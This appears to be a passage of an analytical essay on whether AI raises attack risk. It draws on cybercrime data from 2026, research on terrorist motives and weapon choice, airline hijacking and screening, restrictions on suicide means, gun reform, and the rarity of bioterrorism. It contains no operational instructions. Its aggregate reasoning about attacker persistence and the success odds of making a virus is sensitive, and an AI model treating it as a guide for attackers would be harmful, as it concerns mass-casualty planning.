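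Fluent writing may not even help scammers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply, which saves them from wasting time on the others. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures, in which case the increase was still to come. The models they tested have since become obsolete.

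In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, built nine scenarios to estimate how AI affects attacks and the damage they cause. Each scenario had four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

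These results are structured guesses, not observations of crime. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and a language model playing the part of five experts supplied the rest. On the scenario both assessed, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk than the model did, in some places more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The number of people who attempt biological attacks is similarly uncertain.

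Data on real attacks in 2026 show less change than many people feared. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a review for the security company VulnCheck, recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45%, so the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The AI company Anthropic had reported about 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published flaws, and attackers had exploited one.

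Most of those flaws had been found and reported, whereas a criminal who found a flaw with AI would keep quiet about it. If many criminals were finding flaws this way, more attacks should come to light before anyone else has published the flaw. But Garrity found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. Root Evidence likewise found no rise in the share exploited before a patch existed.

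Attackers do seem to be getting faster. In Garrity's data, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reported in March that the number of exploited flaws of high or critical severity had risen by 105%, and its chief scientist thinks AI is behind a move towards attacks that don't depend on tricking a user. Rapid7 counted only severe flaws and published its figure before most of Garrity's period had passed, so the two results don't directly conflict. Each company's findings also suit its business, since Rapid7 sells detection and response and Root Evidence sells help in deciding which few flaws to fix.

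Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the ratio for 2026 may still rise. Counting flaws would also miss an increase in fraud that needs no flaw, or in the number of victims per flaw. The evidence suggests that attacks did not surge suddenly by mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out a substantial increase in harm.

### What carries over to biology

Profit explains much of the volume of computer crime, but starting an epidemic offers almost no profit. Someone who releases a pathogen can't collect money from the people it infects. A criminal might threaten a release to extort a payment, but carrying out the threat would bring in nothing more. An attacker also can't easily repeat an attempt that takes months, or stay safely away from a disease that spreads. And a government would search much harder for the person who started an epidemic than for someone who stole $200.

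The frequency of computer attacks is poor evidence of how often people would use biological weapons if they could. Many criminals already carry out computer attacks, and they can use AI to lower their costs or reach more victims. Biology has no comparable group, so AI would add to the number of attacks mainly by giving the capability to people who lack it now. Few of them may want to use it, just as few people who can drive use a vehicle as a weapon.

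Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about adoption does apply to biology. Better phishing emails made little visible difference because something else was limiting criminals. Better explanations of biology would likewise make little difference if the main obstacle were practical laboratory skill. In computing, a capability can also exist for some time before many people misuse it, so little misuse in the first few years would be weak evidence of safety.

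Florêncio and Herley's explanation of why weak targets escape attack is the one that carries over least to biology. It assumes an attacker who must profit across many attempts and gives up on methods that lose money. A person who wants to cause one epidemic needs only one success and may not care what the failures cost. Careful laboratories and suppliers do not protect careless ones from such a person, who can keep looking until one makes a mistake.

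## Why do most people who could cause mass harm never try?

Many people could attack strangers with a car, a gun or an airliner, and hardly any do. Possible reasons include conscience, fear of punishment, the lack of any goal that mass death would serve, a preference for simpler weapons, fear of losing supporters, and the brevity of most violent impulses. Several of these could apply at once, but they don't all restrain the same people, and some would weaken much more than others if a weapon became easier to make.

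The rates for cars and airliners rule out some simple explanations. Driving into a crowd is quick and easy, so neither the effort required nor the chance that the impulse will fade first can explain why so few people do it. Fear of prison can't explain why so few suicidal pilots kill their passengers too.

### Conscience and fear

Most people would find killing a stranger abhorrent, and this is probably the strongest restraint. It is also the hardest to measure, because crime statistics don't distinguish people held back by conscience from people who were never tempted. Neither group appears in them.

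Economists have studied mild malice in laboratory games. Typically, two players each receive some money, and each can destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. Some players do, and more do when the victim can't tell whether a person or chance was responsible. Shame or fear of retaliation therefore seems to hold back some people who would otherwise act out of spite.

The games are weak evidence about mass violence, though, because the victim loses only a few dollars and the experimenter offers destruction as a permitted move that takes seconds. If one player in ten destroyed money, that would be 100,000 per million in a single session. The United States has about 0.03 vehicle attacks per million people per year, so almost none of the spite seen in these games can lead to killing.

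Approval of violence is also much more common than violence. A 2003 review by the anthropologist Scott Atran, quoted in Gwern's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, reports that 70 to 80% of Palestinians endorsed "martyr operations" by the summer of 2002. Few of them ever took part in one. Atran also describes interviews by the psychologist Ariel Merari's team with 32 of the 34 families of suicide bombers from before 1998. The bombers were ordinary in education and personality and showed no suicidal symptoms. Merari holds the organisations that recruited them mostly responsible. In cells of three to six people, trainers built up a mutual commitment to die, and bombers usually recorded a video testament before the attack.

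These recruitment methods seem designed to overcome reluctance and keep recruits from backing out. Recruiters would hardly need them if approval were enough to make people act. A lone actor doesn't face this pressure from recruiters, but also has nobody nearby to object.

An attacker's fear of punishment depends on what they still have to lose. *Deterring Terrorism* argues that states can deter many terrorists, including some religious fanatics. Major attacks take long preparation, and some of the people who support them are less committed than the attackers, so the threat of punishment can deter these supporters early in the process. For the most committed terrorists, the paper proposes threatening their political goals instead of their lives or liberty.

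Neither approach works well against one person who needs no supporters and has no political goal. Such a person could still fear discovery, and the risk adds up over a long project. A 5% chance of discovery each month would reach 46% over a year. But lone attackers often go unnoticed for a long time. Righetti cites research by Smith and colleagues in which lone wolves averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. It isn't clear how much illegal work the loners did in that time, and police have little to find while someone is only thinking about an attack.

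### What mass death would achieve

Brian Jenkins studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation in the 1970s. Foley's article *Sedition on the television*, in the British magazine *The Spectator*, quotes an early version of his conclusion about terrorists: "What they want is a lot of viewers, not a lot of corpses." Jenkins thought that they staged their attacks for television and that the killing was incidental.

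He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. Anything associated with the word "atomic" would frighten the public, so terrorists could get most of the benefit from a hoax. They would have little reason to do the difficult work of building a bomb, or to accept the revulsion that would follow if they used one.

Jenkins later revised the dictum, writing that many of the newer terrorists wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. The attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and it is hard to explain those deaths as incidental to a search for publicity. The revision doesn't mean that most terrorists now want to kill as many people as possible. Righetti cites Global Terrorism Database figures showing that only 25% of attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States killed anyone. The nonlethal attacks include both failed attempts to kill and attacks that were never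 meant to kill.

A group that wants something from a government also has to be able to stop its attacks. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, hypothesise that groups with limited aims try to wear a government down with persistent pain until it concedes. This works only if the government believes the pain will end once it gives in, and nobody could promise that about an epidemic. Olvera's practitioners add that an attacker can't time or aim a virus, and that vaccinating one's own side in advance would be hard to hide.

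Mass killing can also drive away a group's supporters, who provide money, shelter and recruits. Leaders have the most to lose from this. *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Abrahms, 2015) reports that operatives become more inclined to attack civilians as they get further from the leadership and gain autonomy. A lone actor has no leader and may have no supporters to offend. Abrahms studied members of organisations, so the finding suggests, but doesn't prove, that loners are less restrained. Fear of losing supporters is therefore most likely to restrain organised groups, which tend to have more money and people than a loner. It would do little to deter the few people who want mass death for its own sake.

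### How attackers choose weapons

People who do attack nearly always use familiar weapons. In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) randomly sampled 5,000 terrorist attacks between 1980 and 2005 from a database of about 22,000, leaving out those in which the weapon was unknown. The table lists the main weapons, and some attacks involved more than one.

| Weapon | Attacks | Share of the 5,000 |
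|---|---|---|
| Bombs and other planted explosives | 2,336 | 47% |
| Firearms | 1,511 | 30% |
| Fire and firebombs | 550 | 11% |
| Rockets | 227 | 4.5% |
| Mortars | 199 | 4.0% |
| Hand grenades | 168 | 3.4% |
| Knives and sharp objects | 70 | 1.4% |
| Chemical agents | 16 | 0.3% |
| Biological agents | 2 | 0.04% |

Jackson and Frelinger attribute the popularity of guns and bombs partly to their versatility. The same gun can be used for an assassination or a kidnapping. Bombs come in many sizes, and a group that wants to make a threat without killing anyone can build one that won't go off. Skills also fade without practice, so a small group does better with one or two weapons that suit most purposes. The fifty most active groups in the sample used five kinds of weapon on average, and almost all of those that used three or fewer relied heavily on guns, explosives or both.

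Terrorists turn to more elaborate weapons where simple ones don't work. They used mortars and rockets largely against defended targets, and ordinary explosives mostly against undefended ones. Hamas turned to mortars and rockets because Israel's security barrier kept its suicide bombers out, an example of displacement. A difficult weapon is therefore attractive mainly when it can do something the attacker wants that a bomb can't.

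The sample has gaps. Before 1998 the database covered only international terrorism, so it misses most of the Provisional IRA's mortar attacks in Northern Ireland. It also can't show how many groups tried to make a chemical or biological weapon and gave up. But the difference between 3,800 attacks with guns or explosives and 18 with chemical or biological agents is too large for these gaps to explain.

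A group's goals and size also affect whether it chooses guns or bombs. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017) tested this in *Choose Your Weapon* with data on more than 350 groups. In their theory, groups with few recruits avoid guns because a gunman runs a higher risk than someone who leaves a bomb and walks away. Groups that want to keep order in a territory need guns because they are more precise. The data supported both effects, except for militias and groups whose goals cross national borders. The exception for cross-border groups matters here because it means the theory works least well for the groups with the most expansive goals.

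Attackers choosing a weapon are therefore comparing cost, reliability, control and publicity. Suppose that a bomb plot takes a month and works half the time, while a new weapon takes a year and works 1% of the time. A loner who expects to die or go to prison after one attack would choose the new weapon only if he valued its result more than 50 times as highly as the bomb's, even ignoring the extra eleven months. A group that can keep attacking could expect six successful bombings in that year, so it would have to value the new weapon's result more than 600 times as highly as that of one bombing.

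If a tool cut the work to three months and raised the chance of success to 20%, those multiples would fall to 2.5 for the loner and 7.5 for the group. An attacker who wants publicity or a concession might still prefer the bomb. Ten deaths can dominate the news for a week, and 10,000 wouldn't bring a thousand times as much attention. An attacker who dislikes uncontrolled killing might see the larger number as a drawback.

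A group that values every death equally, however, would choose the new weapon even before the tool made it easier. If a bomb kills ten people and the new weapon kills 10,000, six successful bombings kill 60 people, while a 1% chance of success with the new weapon gives an expected 100 deaths. Few groups have made this choice, which suggests either that few groups want to kill as many people as possible or that they think their chance of success is far below 1%.

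AI can also improve familiar weapons. Olvera argues that it makes bombings and cyberattacks easier too, so it hasn't yet much changed which weapons attackers choose. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense, predicts that attackers who use AI will use it mostly for guns and explosives, partly because incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons terrorist attacks fail. If AI doubled every weapon's success rate, the ranking of weapons by success rate would stay the same. The ranking would change only if AI multiplied a harder weapon's success rate by more than an easier one's. This is possible because a bomb that already works half the time can at most become twice as reliable.

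### Do attackers choose well?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that attackers choose weapons and targets to suit their goals. In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) calls the general version of this assumption the strategic model. According to the model, terrorists have fairly stable political aims, compare the likely political results of their options, and choose terrorism when they expect it to achieve more politically than the alternatives.

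Abrahms lists seven habits of terrorist groups that contradict the view that they attack civilians to achieve political goals. For instance, such attacks seldom achieve the groups' stated aims. Abrahms found that none of 28 well-known campaigns achieved its policy goals this way, and Gwern quotes his later summary of a larger study, in which 4% of 648 groups obtained their strategic demands. Groups also often reject offers that would give them much of what they demand. Many attacks are anonymous, so governments cannot concede anything to the attackers. Groups with identical programmes often fight each other more than their common enemy.

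His own explanation is that people who join are rational, but mainly want close ties and solidarity with other members. This would explain why groups carry on after their cause has failed or succeeded, since members would lose their friends if the group broke up.

Gwern extends the argument and adds status as a motive. If terrorists wanted to do as much damage as possible, he argues, they would repeat their cheapest and most harmful attacks, but they rarely do. Al-Qaeda spent about $500,000 on the attacks of September 2001, and Osama bin Laden claimed that they cost America more than $500 billion. Yet when al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen sent Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab to blow up an airliner in 2009, he chose a flight to Detroit instead of one to Houston or Chicago because the ticket was cheaper. In another essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, he says that most terrorists prepare badly and act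 on impulse, and that the most common number of casualties in an attack is close to zero. Gwern concludes that they are either stupid or not mainly interested in killing.

The low death tolls are weaker evidence of incompetence than they seem. In Jackson and Frelinger's sample, 63% of the attacks with explosives and 71% of those with fire targeted buildings or other structures. Some of those buildings were occupied, but when an attacker burns down an empty shop at night, the lack of deaths isn't a sign of incompetence. Jackson and Frelinger admit that they usually gave the attackers the benefit of the doubt when inferring intent.

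Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, reply to Abrahms that a strategic account can explain all seven habits if it includes what happens inside a group, especially between leaders and followers. A group has reason to fight a rival with the same programme if both need the same recruits and donors, even if the fight doesn't help defeat the government. A leader might also refuse a good offer because accepting it would split the movement.

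This reply is plausible, but it makes the strategic model harder to test, since almost any behaviour can serve some internal purpose. A low success rate doesn't settle the matter either, because a group with a 4% chance of winning might have had no better option. However, Gwern also cites research by Chenoweth and Stephan on 323 campaigns, which found that non-violent ones were more likely to win concessions. Both sides think that relations among members shape what a group does, but they disagree about whether politics or companionship comes first.

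Almost all of this evidence is about groups. Someone who works alone gets no companionship from the work, though online admirers or the prospect of fame might partly make up for that.

### What they would do with a new weapon

If attackers are good strategists, they should adopt a new weapon soon after it becomes better than a bomb for their purposes. The rate of attacks with it could then rise suddenly when some tool makes it cheap enough. Groups with political aims would still avoid a weapon they couldn't control, however cheap it was.

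If Jenkins's original dictum is right, though, a frightening new weapon might lead to many more incidents without many more deaths. It would appeal to people who want publicity, but they could get that from threats, hoaxes or a small release of something that doesn't spread.

If attackers mostly want belonging or status, we would expect them to copy what their friends and heroes do. They would ignore even an effective new weapon for years, until someone used it in a celebrated attack. Secret laboratory work would also have little appeal, because it offers no company, and no recognition until the end. Incompetent attackers would often start on weapons they couldn't finish. They could also gain the most from a tool that plans and corrects their work.

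Vehicle attacks increased after jihadist propaganda and a few notorious examples, which suggests that the attackers were driven more by imitation than by calculation. Righetti cites a study that found jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, about half of them by people with no connection to a group. Such waves are hard to predict from the cost of the weapon.

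But notoriety doesn't always lead to imitation. COVID-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do, but it doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda, according to research that Righetti cites. This may be because no attacker had caused the pandemic, so there was nobody to imitate. A group's caution about a new method can delay an attack without preventing it. Al-Qaeda's leaders hesitated over the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, and then approved it.

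### How long would-be attackers keep going

Someone who is angry for an afternoon has time to drive into a crowd, but not to finish a project that takes months. Because most impulses are brief, attacks that require long projects could be much rarer than vehicle attacks. The size of the difference depends on how many people persevere.

Righetti estimated how many people who put at least a month of effort into an epidemic attack would continue for longer. He used a database of bomb plots and biological crimes, in which the researcher Rose Hadshar estimated from public reports how many months each took to plan. He also surveyed biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. The table shows both sources beside his own estimate.

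| Effort of at least | Past plots | Survey | Righetti's estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46–58% | about 35% | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 37–64% | about 15% | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 5–45% | about 5% | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 5–25% | about 1% | 4% | 1–20% |

A third source was a dataset of what lone attackers did before their attacks, most of which were shootings or bombings. About half did something that took effort comparable to firearms training for the attack, and about a quarter did something comparable to raising money. Righetti used an AI system to help judge how much effort each activity took. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

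The estimates follow a simple rule, in which the number of people still working halves each time the duration doubles:

*share still working after t months ≈ 1 ÷ t*

The rule gives 33% at three months and 8% at twelve, which nearly matches the table. (This starts the count at one month, as Righetti's table does. His text starts it at 1.5 months, which would leave 50% at three months.) Half of those who reach one month give up within the next month, compared with about one in thirteen of those who reach a year. People who last a long time are unusually committed, so they are less likely to stop.

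The past plots probably make attackers look more persistent than they are, because someone who quietly gave up after six weeks would seldom appear in public reports. The survey avoids this problem, but its respondents had hardly any real cases to go on. A plot's duration can also include long periods when nobody worked on it. Righetti assumes that people with different levels of education are equally persistent, although he thinks experts might try for longer because they expect to succeed.

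Even with these uncertainties, early dropouts matter a lot when success takes a long time. In the survey, the median estimate of the chance that someone with only a bachelor's degree in science or engineering could make a virus was 0.8% after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. If 1,000 such people each worked for only a month, and nobody can succeed in under three months, none of them would make a virus.

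| Stops after | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 months | 680 | 0% | 0 |
| 3–6 months | 160 | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| 6–12 months | 80 | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 12 months or more | 80 | 7% | 5.6 |

The 80 people who last a year are only 8% of those who began, but they account for 58% of the successes. Righetti's own calculation gives 63%. These are successes in the laboratory, and an attacker would still have to avoid the police and carry out the attack.

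If a tool gave people the same chance of success after three months that they would otherwise have after twelve, 320 people would last long enough to benefit instead of 80. Expected successes would rise from about 10 to 22, even if nobody became more persistent or more willing to kill. A tool that helped only after a year of work would benefit only those 80, so Righetti thinks AI would have to cut the time novices need to three to six months to have a large effect.

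## What happens to attacks when access becomes easier or harder?

Drivers, pilots and computer criminals differ in what they want, what they risk and how easily the police can find them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of access. Better evidence comes from cases where one method suddenly became harder while people's grievances stayed roughly the same. Motives across a country seldom change in a few weeks, so if attacks fall within weeks of a new obstacle, the obstacle is the most likely cause.

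These cases can mislead too. Governments usually act when attacks are at their worst, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever the government does. Governments also often introduce several measures together, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

### The wave of hijackings

The first recorded hijacking of an American airliner took place on 1 May 1961, when a hijacker diverted a flight from Miami to Cuba. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes counted the hijackings and attempts that followed.

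| Period | US airliners | US, per year | Elsewhere | Elsewhere, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 1.1 | 19 | 2.7 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 25 | 174 | 35 |
| 1973 – September 1976 | 11 | 2.9 | 56 | 15 |

Most of the early American hijackers wanted a free trip to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to escape prosecution. In 1969, 96% of them tried to get there. Landes found that the authorities caught only 15% of the 1968 hijackers within a year, down from 80% in the early 1960s.

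Hijackers also copied each other. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, describe a 1986 study by Holden of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972. Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, after a median delay of 60 days, and each successful hijacking for extortion led to two, after a median of 44 days. Failed hijackings and hijackings abroad inspired none. Imitation accounted for 53% of the transport attempts and 85% of the extortion attempts.

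The most famous hijacker whom others copied was the man known as D. B. Cooper, who extorted $200,000 from an airline in November 1971, parachuted from the aircraft and disappeared. Horlick (1972) reports in *The Public and Private International Response to Aircraft Hijacking* that Cooper became a minor folk hero, and that five of the six attempted American hijackings in January 1972 were for extortion. All five failed. Landes counted seventeen attempts to repeat Cooper's escape, and every one ended in death or capture. The attempts had stopped by the end of 1972, before airports began to search every passenger. Landes thinks the poor odds and long sentences deterred people.

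Holden's figures imply that an obstacle can reduce attempts even if it doesn't directly discourage anyone. Suppose each success inspires *k* further attempts and a share *p* of attempts succeed. Each attempt then leads on average to *p × k* more, and those lead to others in turn. If *p × k* is less than 1, one spontaneous attempt eventually grows to

*total attempts = 1 ÷ (1 − p × k)*

For extortion, *k* is 2 and *p × k* is 0.85, so about 43% of attempts must have succeeded, and each spontaneous attempt led to a total of 6.7 attempts, including itself. If security had cut the success rate to 5%, that total would have been 1.1. Attempts would have fallen by more than 80%, even if just as many people had thought of the idea for themselves.

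This calculation assumes that imitation caused the clusters, rather than something else that prompted several people at once. Dugan and her colleagues partly confirm Holden's result. Using hijackings from 1947 to 1985, they found that new attempts came sooner after several successful hijackings close together, but not after several attempts close together when successes and failures were counted alike. The effect was clear worldwide and for flights from outside the United States, but not for American flights alone.

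Similar patterns may exist in other kinds of terrorism. In *Dynamics of terrorism*, Hamilton and Hamilton (1983) fitted contagion models to international terrorism in 16 countries. They found some evidence that its spread was harder to reverse in richer, more democratic and better educated societies.

### Screening and the fall

*The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes how the first passenger checks used a checklist designed to pick out no more than three travellers in every thousand, whom staff could then check for weapons. It also reports that people found abandoned weapons outside terminals after the checks began. Some may have belonged to would-be hijackers who gave up at the first sign of difficulty, though others probably belonged to travellers who didn't want to explain them.

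Cuba also made hijacking a crime in October 1970, and armed marshals began flying on selected American flights. In November 1972, three men seized a Southern Airways flight and threatened to crash it into a nuclear reactor unless they received $10 million. CFR Education says this case led the US government to require searches of all passengers and their hand luggage from 5 January 1973. That February, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and American airports had to station police at passenger checkpoints.

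Time magazine reported that no domestic airline had a hijacking in the first five months of the searches. Landes found only one hijacking of an American airliner in all of 1973.

Dugan and her colleagues estimated how much the combined measures of early 1973 changed the rate of new attempts, after allowing for the long-term trend and other features of each hijacking. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages.

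| Attempts | Number studied | Change in rate after February 1973 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | Yes |
| Flights from the US | 265 | −80% | Yes |
| Flights from elsewhere | 556 | −48% | Yes |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% | Yes |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −63% | Yes |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47% | No |

They conclude that the measures deterred ordinary hijackers but not terrorists, but the table's best estimate for terrorists is still a fall of nearly half. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. Chance could easily explain the difference between terrorists and other hijackers. Terrorists may have been harder to deter, but these data can't show that obstacles have no effect on them.

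Landes tested the rival explanation that hijacking was a worldwide fad that was already fading, using hijackings abroad as a measure of the fad's strength. He calculated that halving the number of foreign hijackings between 1968 and 1972 would have been associated with 15 to 19% fewer hijackings in the United States. Catching 80% of American hijackers instead of 45% would have been associated with 55 to 63% fewer. If the link between American hijackings and American arrests and sentences was a coincidence, those arrests and sentences should also have predicted the number of hijackings abroad, but they didn't.

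Landes forecast from the pattern before 1973 that, without the searches and the higher capture rate, there would have been 41 to 60 more American hijackings by September 1976 than the 11 that occurred, though the upper figure is 67 in his summary. A simpler check is to compare with other countries. If American hijackings had fallen only as much as those elsewhere, there would have been about 40, or 29 more than there were. This comparison probably understates the effect, because other countries were adopting similar searches.

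But hijacking was also becoming less attractive. As Americans learned how Cuba treated hijackers, the share of hijackers trying to go there fell from 96% in 1969 to 25% in 1972. Landes also thinks the agreement with Cuba may have contributed to the decline after 1973. The searches therefore don't explain the whole decline, although neither Cuba's treatment of hijackers nor the agreement explains well why hijackings fell so suddenly in a year when most hijackers were no longer going to Cuba.

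Landes estimated that the searches cost $3.2 million to $9.3 million in 1974 dollars for each hijacking they prevented, not counting the time passengers lost.

### Where the hijackers went

Some terrorists seem to have switched to other methods after metal detectors made hijacking harder. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that terrorist groups, like businesses, have scarce resources, and that they turn to similar kinds of attack when one kind becomes harder.

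Kidnapping is a close substitute for hijacking because both can win a ransom, the release of prisoners or press attention. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that hijackings dropped steeply in the three years after January 1973, while other hostage-taking rose greatly. The kidnappings of the 1970s caused more casualties than the hijackings, so the change in these groups' tactics may have made matters worse. Stronger security at American embassies similarly reduced attacks on embassy grounds but increased attacks on diplomats elsewhere.

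CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review that combined the results of five studies of airport security. The reviewers estimated that airport security prevented about six hijackings per unit of time and added about seven attacks of other kinds. The change in the total was not statistically significant.

Screening still had value despite the extra attacks, because those were acts of terrorism and most American hijackers weren't terrorists. Dugan and her colleagues classified only five of the hijackings that began in the United States before 1986 as terrorist. Displacement depends on whether another method can give the attacker the same thing. An assassination, for example, wouldn't have helped someone who wanted to get to Cuba. For most American hijackers, the obvious alternatives were ordinary crimes or giving up. Obstacles can also reduce attacks that they weren't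 aimed at. Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats.

The fall in hijackings didn't last everywhere. Hijackers found ways around the searches in the late 1970s, and a group of people seeking asylum in Cuba added to the numbers soon afterwards. American attempts rose from two in 1973, by Dugan and her colleagues' count, to 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983, about half the peak of 39 in 1969. Hijacking later became rare, with three cases worldwide in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings, once relatively common, are rare today*.

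### Obstacles to suicide

Research on suicide gives the clearest evidence that small obstacles can save lives. British homes once used poisonous gas, which accounted for more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. The gas industry then gradually replaced it with a much safer fuel. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported that total suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides were rising in most of Europe. That fall of about 2,000 is close to the roughly 2,300 gas suicides in 1963. Some people probably turned to other methods, but most apparently did not.

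The industry changed the gas for commercial reasons, so the timing had nothing to do with a peak in suicides. Even a brief obstacle can help. In 2006 the Israeli army stopped many soldiers from taking their rifles home at weekends, though they still had them during the week. Gad Lubin and colleagues found that suicides fell by about 40%, mainly because fewer soldiers shot themselves at weekends.

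Suicidal crises are often short, and many people in them are unsure whether they want to die. If the most familiar method is unavailable for a few hours, the crisis may pass or someone may intervene. By contrast, a person who has worked on an attack for six months has kept going through many changes of mood, so a weekend's delay is unlikely to stop him. Attackers who belong to a group also have other people to encourage them and help solve problems.

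On the other hand, a long project brings many more failures and delays, and each one could lead an attacker to quit. Righetti's estimates of perseverance suggest that most people who begin would quit within a few months. People prevented from causing an epidemic could also be less likely to switch methods than people prevented from attempting suicide, because they have few other ways to get the same result. The suicide studies show that some people with a strong wish to die don't look for another method, but we can't infer from them what share of committed attackers would do the same.

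### Explosives and guns

Since September 2014, the European Union has restricted explosives precursors, which are chemicals that can be used to make bombs. Its rules bar the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious transactions. Stricter rules took effect in February 2021. According to their preamble, the earlier rules reduced the threat, but stronger controls were needed.

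That claim is hard to test. The attackers in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 all used homemade explosives, so the first rules did not stop organised or determined people. Many other attackers in Europe in those years used vehicles or knives. Perhaps the rules pushed some of them away from bombs, but jihadist propagandists were recommending these simpler weapons at the same time. No one knows how many people tried to buy a restricted chemical, were refused and gave up.

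The effects of Australia's gun reform are easier to measure, though researchers still dispute them. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australian governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, tightened licensing and bought back about 650,000 guns. Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings that each killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to the reform, and none in the decade after it. If such shootings happened independently at the earlier rate, the chance of a decade without one would be about 1 in 1,400.

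That calculation overstates the evidence if mass shooters imitate one another, because imitation produces both clusters and long gaps. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out that New Zealand also went more than a decade without a mass shooting after 1997, although it had not banned the same weapons. But in 2019, an Australian used semi-automatic weapons to kill 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Australia's gap has also ended. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, and researchers disagree about how much the reform sped up the decline.

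The reform probably made mass shootings less likely, but two countries and a few dozen events are too little data to estimate by how much. The hijacking evidence is stronger because there were hundreds of attempts and hijackings fell immediately.

### When a hard method becomes easy

These cases suggest that an obstacle first stops the people who care least about the attack or who have an acceptable alternative. More determined people switch to another method that serves their purpose, or look for a way past the obstacle if there isn't one. An obstacle that makes attacks fail also removes the successes that others would copy. Publicity can make a method more popular even when access hasn't changed, as in the wave of vehicle attacks.

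If a hard method became easy, the first newcomers would therefore include people who had wanted to use it but not enough to struggle with it for months. Others would be attackers who would otherwise have used bombs, guns or cyberattacks. Those who switched would not add to the number of attackers, but they could cause many more deaths if the new method was more lethal.

Hijacking gives a rough idea of the scale. Reversing an 80% fall in attempts would multiply them by five. Reversing the estimated 47% fall among terrorists would nearly double them, though the data are also compatible with no increase or a fourfold one. These figures describe people who could already buy an airline ticket, so they measure a change in attempts per person. A tool that made biological weapons easier to make would also increase the number of people with the capability. The two increases would multiply, so if ten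 times as many people had the capability and each was twice as likely to try, there would be twenty times as many attempts.

The fivefold figure does not apply directly to epidemics. Many hijackers wanted money or a journey and hoped to survive, and the searches deterred such people. Starting an epidemic provides neither money nor a journey, so there may be far fewer weakly motivated people who would do it if it became easy. The figure for terrorists is a better guide, but most of them also wanted something they could get by taking hostages but not by starting an epidemic.

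Imitation would also be slower. Someone inspired by Cooper could act within weeks, but copying an epidemic attack might take a year of work. If the epidemic looked natural, nobody would know there was an attacker to imitate. But if the public learned that one person had caused it deliberately, other people would know that the method worked and that someone like them could use it.

The least committed newcomers would also be the easiest to deter. Suppose a tool removed the main technical difficulty but left smaller obstacles, such as a supplier's identity check or a long wait for equipment. The smaller obstacles would have made little difference while almost nobody could get past the technical difficulty. Once many people could, the smaller obstacles would prevent more attempts, even if they never stopped the most determined attacker.

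## Why has bioterrorism been so rare?

Bioterrorist attacks have been rare, and almost all of the historical record comes from a period when biological weapons were hard to make. The Global Terrorism Database lists 38 biological attacks among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks from 1970 to 2019, or roughly one in 5,000. Leitenberg notes in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* that bioterrorism killed no Americans in the twentieth century. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people.

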